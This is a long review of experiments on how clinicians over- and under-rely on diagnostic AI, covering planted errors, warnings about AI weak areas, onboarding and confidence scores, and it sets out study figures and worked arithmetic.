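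Roughly half the clinicians (226) also saw a heatmap whenever a score exceeded 50. It coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most affected the score. For pneumonia, the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that the researchers had trained to predict age. They presented its output as a pneumonia score, so the heatmap coloured the patient's bones instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to see from such pictures that the model was not working properly. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the heatmap and 11.3 without it, and the explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. With the ordinary AI, accuracy rose by 4.4 points with the heatmap and 2.9 without it.

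Each clinician used the biased AI only three times, which is too few to work out a rule such as "everyone over 80". The experiment therefore shows more about whether clinicians catch a wrong score by checking it against the patient than about whether they can discover a weak area. They often failed to catch the wrong score, even with a picture of the error on the screen.

### Errors planted among good advice

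Clinicians who know more about AI might be harder to mislead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half were offered unaltered suggestions, while the other half were offered suggestions into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

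Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed set, and the difference after adjustment was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the flawed group. Three of the six cases were the same for everyone, so if the groups did equally well on those, the gap in correct leading diagnoses on the three flawed cases was about 29 points.

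That gap does not measure over-reliance alone, because nobody in the trial worked without ChatGPT. A physician who recognised and ignored every flawed suggestion would still have lost the help that the other group received. Nor did the trial include untrained physicians, so the course may have protected its graduates to some extent, though clearly not enough. (Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, have since tried nudges as a remedy.)

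Experience in the task itself partly protects clinicians from wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This comparison is also between good and bad advice, so it overstates how much accuracy readers would have lost compared with having no advice.

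An earlier experiment suggests that clinicians partly recognize bad advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest films, each with a written diagnosis. Two of the eight diagnoses were wrong. The radiologists rated the wrong advice a full point lower on the study's quality scale, and the other physicians rated it 0.4 points lower. Both groups were also less confident when their own diagnoses were wrong. But 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong. Only 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians resisted it both times.

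Much of the harm from wrong AI advice occurred on chest X-rays with features known to mislead human readers, such as disease hidden behind the heart or at the very top of the lung. Clinicians are least able to catch the AI's errors where their own reading is weak, so a weakness they share with the AI is more dangerous than one only the AI has.

### When the patients' outcomes contradict the AI

A clinician who accepts a wrong answer from an AI might still learn from what happens to the patient. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians that opportunity in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. They recruited 241 physicians through Prolific, an online survey platform, and analysed data from the 223 who passed the attention checks. Each physician treated 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug still under development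 and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

The labels had no bearing on whether patients recovered or whether the drug helped them. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect.

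Physicians followed the labels in both experiments. In the first, where the drug worked, they gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. In the second, where it was useless, they gave it to 78% and 37%. At the end, they rated its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the correct rating for both groups was 50 (the difference between 70% and 20%), and the physicians' average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the others. In the second, the correct rating for both was 0, and the averages were 67.6 and 47.2.

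The feedback failed largely because the physicians' own decisions determined what they saw. The table applies the programmed recovery rates to the average physician's choices.

| Patients, out of 30 with each label | Working drug, "highly sensitive" | Working drug, "less sensitive" | Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | Useless drug, "less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 26.8 | 16.7 | 23.5 | 11.0 |
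| Treated and recovered | 18.8 | 11.7 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| Untreated | 3.2 | 13.3 | 6.5 | 19.0 |
| Untreated and recovered | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| All who recovered | 19.4 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

To find out that the labels were uninformative, a physician had to compare treated patients across the two labels. When the drug worked, the total recoveries made the labels look informative. About 19 "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with only 14 of the others, because the physician trusted the label and treated more of the first group.

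With the useless drug, the totals were equal, but the average physician had seen treatment followed by recovery 16 times in one group and 8 times in the other. Vinas and colleagues point to the causal illusion, a known error in which people credit a treatment because treatment and recovery are both frequent, without asking how often patients recover untreated. Their data fit this account. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. Physicians who gave the useless drug to more of the "less sensitive" patients also rated it more effective in them (a correlation of 0.57), although a correlation can't show which caused which.

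The physicians reasoned less badly in the first experiment than it seems. The 27 treated patients under one label and 17 under the other were too few to rule out a true difference in recovery of up to about 28 points, so a physician who started out believing the AI had little reason to stop. Their reasoning in the second experiment is harder to excuse. Comparing the roughly 35 treated patients with the 25 untreated ones would have placed the drug's effect within about 23 points of zero, far below the ratings the physicians gave.

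The set-up also encouraged deference. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no information about a patient beyond the label, and may well have assumed that someone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI could be sensible under those conditions, and they advise caution in applying the results to real decisions. In the first experiment, physicians rated how reliable the AI had seemed at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but those who gave higher ratings did not follow its labels detectably more.

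Hospitals seldom provide feedback this quick or complete. If the software marks nothing and the radiologist is reassured and orders no CT, she may never learn that it missed a small pneumothorax. If it marks something and a CT follows, she learns whether it was right. She therefore gets more evidence about the software's false alarms than about its misses, which are the problem in her patients lying flat.

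### Good advice that clinicians reject

All of these experiments were designed to show the harm that wrong advice does. Researchers who also count the correct advice that clinicians reject often find that rejecting it does more harm than the wrong advice does.

In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) ran simulations with over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI, spinal X-rays, electrocardiograms and endoscopy of the gut. The professionals made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Its advice raised their average accuracy by only two percentage points. Appropriate reliance, the researchers' measure of how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's, remained well below 50%. The professionals sometimes over-relied on the AI, but under-reliance was more common and did more damage. Cabitza and colleagues attribute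 under-reliance to self-anchoring, the tendency to stay with an answer one has already given.

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024, preprint) also found that rejecting correct AI advice hurt diagnostic performance more than accepting incorrect advice did. In the study, 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CTs. They read every case in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with its prediction and once with its prediction plus annotations on the scan. The annotations reduced under-reliance, especially on difficult cases with a bleed. The participants averaged 28.5 years old and were mostly early in their careers, the group one would expect to defer too much.

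Under-reliance in that study was associated with high uncertainty, which is a problem for the rule that a clinician should defer to a good AI when she is unsure. If people reject correct advice mainly when they are guessing, they reject it where it would help most. But the association could also arise because people are usually unsure about hard cases, where their initial answers are more often wrong and they therefore have more opportunities to reject a correction.

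A hospital might hope to predict which doctors will benefit from AI and give the software to them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested whether such predictions are possible, using data from 140 radiologists, 324 patients and 15 chest X-ray tasks. The radiologists had received training on the AI and seen examples of its predictions. For each finding, they gave a probability from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far it was from a reference probability. Without AI, individual radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

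The average benefit of AI was close to zero, but the AI reduced the error by 0.47 points in the half of the radiologists who benefited more and increased it by 0.36 points in the other half. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit, either separately or in combination.

Skill did not predict benefit from AI either. Measuring both on the same films makes weak readers appear to gain most, because a radiologist who does badly by chance without AI will usually do better on those films the next time, with or without help. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another, the relationship was no longer significant.

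The accuracy of the AI's prediction did matter. The larger its error, the less it helped, both across all findings combined and for half of them individually, and inaccurate predictions made radiologists perform worse. These results are compatible with Dratsch's finding that experienced readers resist wrong suggestions better, because Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of right and wrong advice. A senior radiologist who resists more of the wrong advice may also reject more of the right advice. Giving the software only to junior staff, or only to senior staff, is therefore unlikely to protect patients where the AI is weak.

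### Whether the label "AI" changes the weight

In a 2021 experiment, Gaube and colleagues tested whether clinicians reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the same advice about half a point lower when they thought an AI had produced it, while the other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. The label did not significantly change diagnostic accuracy in either group, so the radiologists appear to have relied on the AI-labeled advice just as much despite rating it lower.

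In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) did find an effect on decisions. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians six invented patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. Each physician estimated the probability of infection, received a positive or negative result, and estimated it again. For some physicians the result came from a dipstick, the urine test they use every day, and for others it came from a hypothetical AI tool that predicted the laboratory culture result from the patient's records. Both groups learned that their source had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%.

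Physicians changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average in response to the dipstick, and by 7.6 points (41%) less in response to the AI. Much of the difference came from physicians who disregarded the AI. In the AI group, 34% changed their estimate by less than three points in most of the cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. The physicians who disregarded the AI tended to work in clinics that used less technology, but they did not differ noticeably from the others in age, sex or quality of prescribing. In written comments, they expressed scepticism and complained that they could not see how the tool worked. Physicians who used it mentioned its accuracy and the extra data behind it, and nobody in either camp mentioned legal liability.

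Physicians who did use the AI treated its positive and negative results as equally informative, although the negative results were more informative. With these figures, a positive result multiplies the odds of infection by 0.80 / 0.40 = 2, and a negative one divides them by 0.60 / 0.20 = 3. If the probability of infection starts at 50%, a positive result should raise it to 67% and a negative one should lower it to 25%. Physicians allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI. They therefore gave the AI's negative results too little weight, and they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

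Huang and colleagues treat the 41% as a departure from correct reasoning, since the two sources were equally accurate. That may be slightly unfair to the physicians. The AI drew on past diagnoses and prescriptions, and the physicians had already read about other illnesses and current medicines in the case description. They had therefore already used some of the AI's evidence, so its result deserved less weight than the dipstick's, which does not depend on such records. But they probably did not reason this way. In a later part of the experiment, the researchers told some physicians that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, and these physicians updated on the two results almost exactly as much as those who believed the results were independent.

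The AI label probably mattered in one experiment and not in the other because the experiments made different comparisons. Gaube and colleagues compared an AI with a human expert, and both gave a finished diagnosis for a film that the doctor could inspect. Huang and colleagues compared an unfamiliar tool with a test that the physicians knew from daily practice, and they recorded small changes in probability that would be missed if diagnoses were only marked right or wrong. People also seem to defer to advice without the AI label. In 2025, Vinas and colleagues ran their drug experiment with anonymous internet users, who also followed the worthless classifications, although these were not described as AI-based.

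### What decides which error dominates

Clinicians in these experiments seem to rely on AI both too much and too little. For yes-or-no questions, two counts are enough to determine which error is more frequent. Take all the cases in which the clinician's first answer differs from the AI's. Let *A* be the number in which the AI is right, *F* the number in which she follows it, and *C* the number in which she follows it and it is right. She then rejects right advice *A* − *C* times and follows wrong advice *F* − *C* times. The difference is

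$$(A - C) - (F - C) = A - F$$

If a clinician follows the AI less often than it is right, she makes more errors of under-reliance than of over-reliance. Her skill at choosing between the answers affects her total number of errors, but not which kind is more frequent.

Experimenters influence *A* by choosing how often the AI is wrong. Planting errors in half the cases, as the Pakistani trial did, leaves fewer disagreements in which the AI is right, so over-reliance is more likely to be the more common error. *F* depends partly on whether clinicians already have an opinion of their own. The physicians treating an invented disease had none and followed the labels, while Cabitza's professionals had already recorded a diagnosis and tended to keep it. The more common error isn't always the more harmful one, since a missed bleed inside the skull usually does more harm than an unnecessary second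 scan.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments from medicine and other fields and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. The same arithmetic helps explain this pattern. When the AI is much stronger, it is right in most disagreements, so a person who overrules it without knowing where it fails will usually be overruling a correct answer. When the person is stronger, she already has most answers right and needs only a few good corrections to gain.

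But an AI can be more accurate than the clinician on ordinary patients and less accurate in a known weak area. The clinician from the earlier example, who was right 80% of the time, disagreed with her AI on 296 of 1,000 patients. Suppose she can't tell good advice from bad and follows the AI in half of those disagreements.

| Disagreements per 1,000 patients | AI right | She follows the AI | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed |
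|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases (208) | 144 | 104 | 72 | 32 |
| Weak area (88) | 24 | 44 | 12 | 32 |
| All (296) | 168 | 148 | 84 | 64 |

She behaves the same way with both groups of patients, but mostly under-relies on the AI in ordinary cases and over-relies on it in the weak area. Auditors who looked at all her patients together would find under-reliance and might recommend that she trust the AI more. If she followed the AI in 70% of disagreements, her errors in those cases would fall from 148 to 140 overall but rise from 44 to 52 in the weak area.

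## Telling clinicians in advance where the AI is weak

A hospital that has found a weak area in its AI could tell clinicians about it, rather than advising them to trust the AI more or less with every patient. For the radiologist reading films of patients lying flat, the Tokyo figures would support a behaviour description such as "When the patient is lying flat, this software marks fewer than four in ten pneumothoraces at the base of the lung. A blank there does not rule one out."

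That statement improves a decision only if five conditions are met. Someone has to find the weak area by testing the AI separately on that group, and the result has to be stated in a form a busy reader can act on. The radiologist has to remember it, perhaps months later, and recognise that the film she is reading belongs to the group. She also needs a better answer than the AI's, from her own reading or from a CT.

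The chain often breaks at the start, because few published tests of commercial products give results by group. Recognition is the link whose failure is easiest to underestimate. Take again the clinician who is right 80% of the time, with an AI that is right in 90% of ordinary cases and 60% of cases in a weak area covering a fifth of her patients. Suppose she always follows the AI unless she thinks the warning applies. If she recognises a share *r* of the weak-area patients and wrongly applies the warning to a share *f* of the ordinary ones, her accuracy changes by

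$$4r - 8f \text{ percentage points}$$

With perfect recognition, she gains the full four points. If she recognises 80% of the weak-area patients but also overrules the AI on 30% of the ordinary ones, she gains less than one point, and if she overrules it on 40% of them, she gains nothing. These mistakes cancel so much of the gain because there are four times as many ordinary patients as weak-area ones. A warning that she remembers only as "be careful with difficult films" may therefore not help at all. If she is no better than the AI in the weak area, she gains nothing even with perfect recognition.

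### Warnings about reviews, satellite images and birds

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested how people respond to warnings about an AI's weaknesses. They also explain that developers don't simply repair known weaknesses because fixing one can create others, and the extra training data can be expensive or hard to find.

The researchers recruited 225 workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned 25 to each combination of three tasks and three conditions. Participants worked alone, saw an AI's answers, or saw the answers together with behaviour descriptions. The researchers told everyone who had the AI that it was 90% accurate. They later excluded 16 participants, mostly for failing an attention check.

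The "AI" was a set of prepared answers. Each participant labelled 30 items. The AI was 95% accurate on 20 ordinary items, 40% accurate on five items from one weak group, and 20% accurate on five from another, so it was right on 22 of the 30, or 73%. The descriptions appeared on screen beside the ten weak-group items, so participants didn't have to remember them or recognise the group themselves.

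In the first task, participants judged whether a hotel review was genuine or invented. The AI was 40% accurate on reviews of fewer than 50 words and 20% accurate on reviews with more than three exclamation marks. People working alone were right about 56% of the time. People given the AI and warnings about these two kinds of review did about 14 percentage points better than that (95% confidence interval 6 to 22), while people given the AI without warnings did not do significantly better overall. But the improvement came from the other reviews, and accuracy on the two kinds covered by the warnings did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

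Cabrera and colleagues suggest that these warnings weren't actionable enough, because participants who knew the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to override it. That explanation doesn't fit a task with only two possible answers, because if an AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed it on every flagged one would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, without reading any reviews.

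So the warnings contained enough information to act on, but participants apparently didn't work out what to do with it. They may have taken "20% accurate" as a reason to fall back on their own judgement, which was little better than chance. They may also have doubted a figure so far from the advertised 90%. With a warning such as "when the AI calls a review like this genuine, it is usually fake", they wouldn't have had to infer what to do, but the experiment didn't include one. Each person also saw only five reviews from each group, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

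Radiologists can rarely benefit from reversing the AI's advice. When the AI flags nothing, that is only weak evidence against a pneumothorax at the base of the lung, but it is still evidence against one. A radiologist who treated the missing flag as a sign of disease would do worse than one who ignored it. In most areas of medicine where the AI is weak, clinicians need to reach their own answer.

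In the satellite task, participants sorted images into ten classes. The AI was weak on clouds and glaciers, and on meadows and golf courses. People working alone were already right about 90% of the time. Neither the AI nor the warnings significantly changed overall accuracy, and the warnings made no significant difference on the flagged images. Participants could tell a glacier from a cloud themselves, so they corrected the AI without needing the warnings.

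The bird task had ten species, and the AI often confused cactus wrens with house wrens and red-bellied woodpeckers with red-headed ones. Overall, participants with the AI and the warnings were more accurate than the AI and more accurate than participants alone (by up to 16 points, though the interval starts at about zero). On woodpeckers, where the AI was 20% accurate, people who saw only its answer did significantly worse than people working alone, and the warning restored their accuracy. They could tell the two woodpeckers apart but had accepted the AI's wrong answers. On wrens, the warning brought no significant gain, perhaps because the two species look much more alike.

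Warnings helped little on satellite images, where people caught the AI's errors anyway. They helped more on woodpeckers, where people had a better answer but weren't using it. A hospital would therefore do best to warn clinicians about the errors they can correct but usually let through. To find those errors, it would need to measure how clinicians perform with the AI, as well as how the AI performs alone.

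Warnings may also affect how people handle cases without them. On ordinary hotel reviews, the AI alone raised accuracy by about 13 points over working unaided, and the AI with warnings raised it by about 20. Cabrera and colleagues think that people who know where the errors are rely more on the AI elsewhere. That would help clinicians who reject too much good advice about ordinary patients. But the difference was only about one point on satellite images, and the study found no significant difference between the two AI conditions on ordinary items in any task. Warnings significantly improved on the AI alone only for the woodpeckers. Participants with warnings didn't report more trust in the AI, so a questionnaire wouldn't have shown whatever changed in their decisions.

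### Error patterns that people can learn

On the ward, the radiologist will often have to remember the warning. How well she can do so depends partly on the kind of errors the AI makes. According to Cabrera and colleagues, a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues found that people worked best with AI systems whose errors were predictable and simple to define.

An error pattern is simple when few features define it. For example, "The AI misses air at the base of the lung when the patient is flat" uses two features. Adding the depth of the air, the rotation of the body and the presence of a drain might describe the errors more exactly, but fewer people would remember the rule. A pattern is predictable when the AI fails on every case that fits it, not just some.

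An AI's weak areas in medicine are rarely predictable in that sense. The Tokyo software does find some pneumothoraces at the base of the lung, so a radiologist will see it succeed there fairly often. If many clinicians each see ten cases from an area where an AI is 60% accurate, and learn every outcome, about one in six will see it get at least eight right and may conclude that it has no weakness there. A written figure based on hundreds of cases is better evidence than a clinician's memory of ten, but the memory will probably feel more convincing to her.

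A software update can also invalidate what clinicians have correctly learned about an AI. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues describe how users learn through repeated use where they can rely on an AI, and argue that developers should keep updates compatible with users' expectations. An update could raise average accuracy but introduce errors on patients for whom the radiologist has learned to trust the software. The hospital would then have to test the new version by patient group and send out a new description before she could safely rely on it again.

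### Teaching by example

A hospital could let users work through cases where the AI succeeds and fails, instead of giving them a sentence to remember. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, assume that people judge a new case by comparing it with similar cases they remember. Their algorithm therefore looks for the examples that would most improve a user's choices about when to defer to the AI if she applied each lesson to similar cases. For each example, the user answers a question, sees the correct answer and the AI's answer, studies two contrasting cases that show where the lesson stops applying, and writes a rule in her own words.

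They tested the method on 150 Mechanical Turk workers, 50 in each of three conditions, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The questions covered 11 topics, such as music, soccer and politics. The simulated AI's errors were as simple and predictable as possible, because it was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. After nine teaching examples, participants answered 15 questions and could hand any of them to the AI without seeing its answer. The rules they had written stayed on the screen.

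Even so, only 25 of the 50 people taught this way wrote down the right lessons. Fourteen wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians, and 11 wrote something irrelevant.

Participants who had learned the right lessons didn't always follow them. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct answer, and the AI scored 46.7 over all the test questions. If participants had given it only questions on topics it was good at, it would have scored close to 100 on them. Instead, it scored 50.7 for participants who had been taught, and 53.4 for those who had written accurate rules. About half of the questions they handed over were on topics where the AI was always wrong. They had the rules in front of them, so they can't have forgotten them. They must have failed to recognise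 the topic or decided to ignore the rule.

Teaching did help with the questions participants kept for themselves. Taught participants scored 67.6 on those, compared with 57.6 for untaught participants who could see the AI's answer before deciding. Overall the two groups scored about the same (58.2 and 57.6), so the lessons roughly made up for not seeing the AI's answer.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar et al., 2023), a later study, used a real AI. Onboarding means training people before they start to use a system. The study's algorithm first records how people rely on the AI without training, then searches for groups of cases where those habits reduce accuracy the most. A language model drafts a description of each group and revises it using counterexamples. In one illustration, the model first described highways at night, then added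 that the highway was uncongested after a comparison with a busy city street.

The participants, recruited online, looked at blurred road images and said whether they showed a traffic light. Others answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. Everyone first received a card with basic facts about the AI, including its average accuracy. Some then worked through lessons on groups of cases, while others saw on-screen recommendations to use or ignore the AI.

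| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, card only | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Card and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Card, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Card and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points over the card alone, a significant difference, but had no effect on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 was far better than the participants at the exam questions, and that its explanations often included expressions of uncertainty, which already gave participants some idea of when to doubt it.

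They attribute the gain on traffic lights to the groups their algorithm found, since a simpler course built on another algorithm's groups did not help significantly. But people who took the simpler course scored 80.4%, and the 2.2-point difference between the courses could easily be chance. Practice with feedback may have produced much of the benefit.

The card for the traffic-light task is a good example of a behaviour description that users can't apply. It listed the AI's accuracy as 90% for images with more than five traffic lights, 62% for images with one to four, and 86% for images with none. A participant deciding whether a blurred image contains a traffic light can't tell which figure applies until she knows the answer.

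Medical results often have the same defect. The radiologist can't use the Tokyo software's poor sensitivity for smaller pneumothoraces to tell whether the software is weak on a particular film, because if she knew the film showed a small pneumothorax, she wouldn't need the software. She can use facts she has before the diagnosis, such as that the patient is lying flat or that the region worrying her is at the base of the lung. Hospitals that test an AI by group should therefore include groups that a clinician can identify before the diagnosis, even if other groups show larger differences.

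### Tutorials, reminders and scores for doctors

Clinicians might make better use of information about where an AI is weak than lay people judging birds or traffic lights, who have little professional knowledge to draw on. Three experiments with doctors come close to testing this, but each lacks a different part of a full test.

Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, gave 20 physicians, most of them radiologists, from seven Dutch medical centres tutorials on an AI that finds lung nodules on CT scans and estimates whether they are malignant. Three example scans showed an obvious cancer, false alarms and missed nodules. Half the physicians also answered questions about the AI's abilities and received feedback on their answers.

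The physicians correctly answered an average of 5.7 out of 11 questions about the AI's strengths and weaknesses before the tutorial and 8.6 after it. Their scores did not improve significantly after they had used the AI on seven more scans, so in this study they learned more from the tutorial than from a short period of use. They retained the knowledge through the session, but the experiment didn't test whether they would retain it for months.

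It is unclear whether the knowledge changed the physicians' decisions. They read each scan without the AI and then with it, and changed their follow-up advice in 12 of 140 assessments. The number of assessments with correct advice rose from 94 to 100. The two tutorials did not lead to significantly different use of the AI, but every physician had received one, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of having a tutorial. The researchers had also planned the study to detect a difference as large as 30% versus 10% in how often physicians used the AI's recommendations, so it could have missed a smaller one. All seven test patients had lung cancer, so the study could provide little evidence on whether physicians could resist an AI that raised suspicion about a healthy patient.

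In a Japanese experiment reported in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) asked some doctors to judge an AI's advice without teaching them anything about the AI. They gave 20 physicians written histories of 20 patients, each with the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. Half of the lists contained the correct diagnosis. For every patient, ten of the physicians had to answer yes or no to whether the list contained it. The other ten were not asked.

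The prompted physicians diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly and the others 46%, a difference that chance could explain. The confidence interval rules out a benefit of more than about four points, so the small sample doesn't fully explain the null result. The prompted physicians recognised 87 of 100 correct lists as correct, but only 36 of 100 wrong lists as wrong. They judged about three-quarters of the lists correct, so the reminder didn't make them sceptical enough.

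Their only basis for scepticism was their own attempt at a diagnosis. Nobody told them where the AI tended to fail, and the selection of cases left no obvious pattern to find. The lists were right half the time, whether the disease was common or uncommon and whether the presentation was typical or atypical.

Sakamoto and colleagues report that physicians were more accurate when they had judged the AI's list correctly (54.5%) than when they had misjudged it (20.8%). This doesn't show that better calibration would produce better diagnoses, because a physician who already knows the diagnosis can check whether it is on the list.

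A third experiment gave doctors real performance figures. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), eight radiologists looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans from 75 patients, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The radiologists were right in 63.2% of cases alone and 66.2% with the AI, while the AI alone was right in 69.3%. At least a month later, each radiologist saw their accuracy alone, the AI's accuracy and their accuracy with its help. They then read 100 cases, 50 of which they had seen before.

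On those 50 repeated cases, the radiologists' accuracy with the AI was 65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after it. The AI alone was right in 70%. The radiologists' final answers agreed with the AI slightly more often in the second round, but the feedback may not be the reason, because in that round the researchers also showed the AI's prediction at the start instead of after an independent reading.

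The first round shows why overall scores might not help. In 181 readings, the radiologist's initial answer differed from the AI's. The AI was right in 109 of these (60%), but the radiologists switched to its answer only 37 times. They chose fairly well when to switch, since the AI was right in 29 of those 37. To improve, they needed to identify more of the disagreements in which the AI was right, but an overall score doesn't show which ones those are. Following the AI more often could have moved them towards its 69% accuracy, but they would have given up correct answers in cases where the AI was wrong.

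In comments after the experiment, some of the radiologists said the AI missed lesions and performed poorly in the transition zone, the inner part of the prostate. Chen and colleagues could have tested that impression by breaking down the results by zone, and included the answer on the feedback page. Instead, the radiologists had to weigh an overall score in the AI's favour against their own memory of its mistakes. After the second round, they still rated its accuracy at only 2.1 out of 5.

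### What clinicians believe and what makers disclose

Without measured results, clinicians work from their own theories of where an AI is weak. *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024) reports a late-2021 survey of Swedish breast radiologists, which received 47 replies from a society of 105. Just over half said they would trust an AI's assessment of a screening exam to a high or somewhat high degree. One radiologist drew the kind of distinction that trust calibration requires, commenting that in their experience the AI deserved fairly high trust on easy cases but fairly low trust when the breast tissue was harder to assess.

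That may be true of the system the radiologist had used, but it could also reflect an assumption that AI does worse on the cases people find difficult. The later audit that compared breast-screening AI with the first human reader found no notable difference by breast density.

Many of the respondents had received little information that could correct such beliefs. More than half of those who had used AI in screening said they had been given too little information to review its accuracy, or weren't sure whether they had been given enough. About three-quarters said that details of the training data would help them decide how far to trust the AI, but only 36% said the same about its code. Several commented, however, that radiologists shouldn't have to study such matters once a regulator had approved a device. Högberg and colleagues conclude that nobody has settled how closely a radiologist is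 supposed to check the AI. Regulatory approval can't settle this, because an approved device may still have weak areas.

The law only partly closes this gap. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the instructions for high-risk systems to state, when appropriate, how the system performs on the specific groups it is intended for. They must also describe known circumstances that could affect its accuracy, which could include a patient lying flat. But these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration recommended in draft guidance in January 2025 that makers describe known limitations and performance in subgroups, but the guidance is not binding. Even a binding rule would put the figures only in the product's documentation, and a hospital would still have to get them to the radiologist in a form she could use while reading a film.

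## Confidence scores, warnings and withheld predictions on single cases

A description of the AI's weak areas helps only a clinician who remembers it and recognises the cases it covers. Software can spare her both tasks by marking individual cases as they come up. It can show a confidence score, attach a warning to doubtful advice or withhold the prediction. All three methods rely on an estimate of how likely the AI is to be wrong about this patient, which can itself be wrong.

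### Confidence scores

A diagnostic model usually computes a probability for each possible answer, and the software can display the probability of the model's chosen answer as a confidence score. The clinician is meant to follow the AI when the score is high and rely more on her own judgement when it is low. This works only if the score is calibrated, which means, for example, that the AI is right on 90% of the cases it scores at 90%.

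A score can be calibrated on average and still be badly wrong in a weak area. Suppose the software gives a score of 90% to 1,000 films and is right on 900 of them, so the score is calibrated overall. It is right on 780 of the 800 ordinary films (97.5%) but only 120 of the 200 films from a weak area (60%). A radiologist who sees "90%" on a weak-area film will trust the AI far too much. The hospital could correct this by displaying 60% on those films, but only if someone has already found the weak area and the software can tell which films belong to it.

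*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested well-calibrated confidence scores on 72 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker judged whether each of 40 people from US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. After answering, they could keep their own answer or use the AI's. Half the workers also saw a score, worded as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from each ten-point band of confidence between 50% and 100%. The AI was right on 75% of these cases, and the workers on their own were right on 65%.

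Workers who saw no score used the AI's answer about equally often however confident the AI was. Those who saw scores used it more often when its confidence was above 80%, so their reliance matched the AI's accuracy better. Their final answers were still not significantly more accurate.

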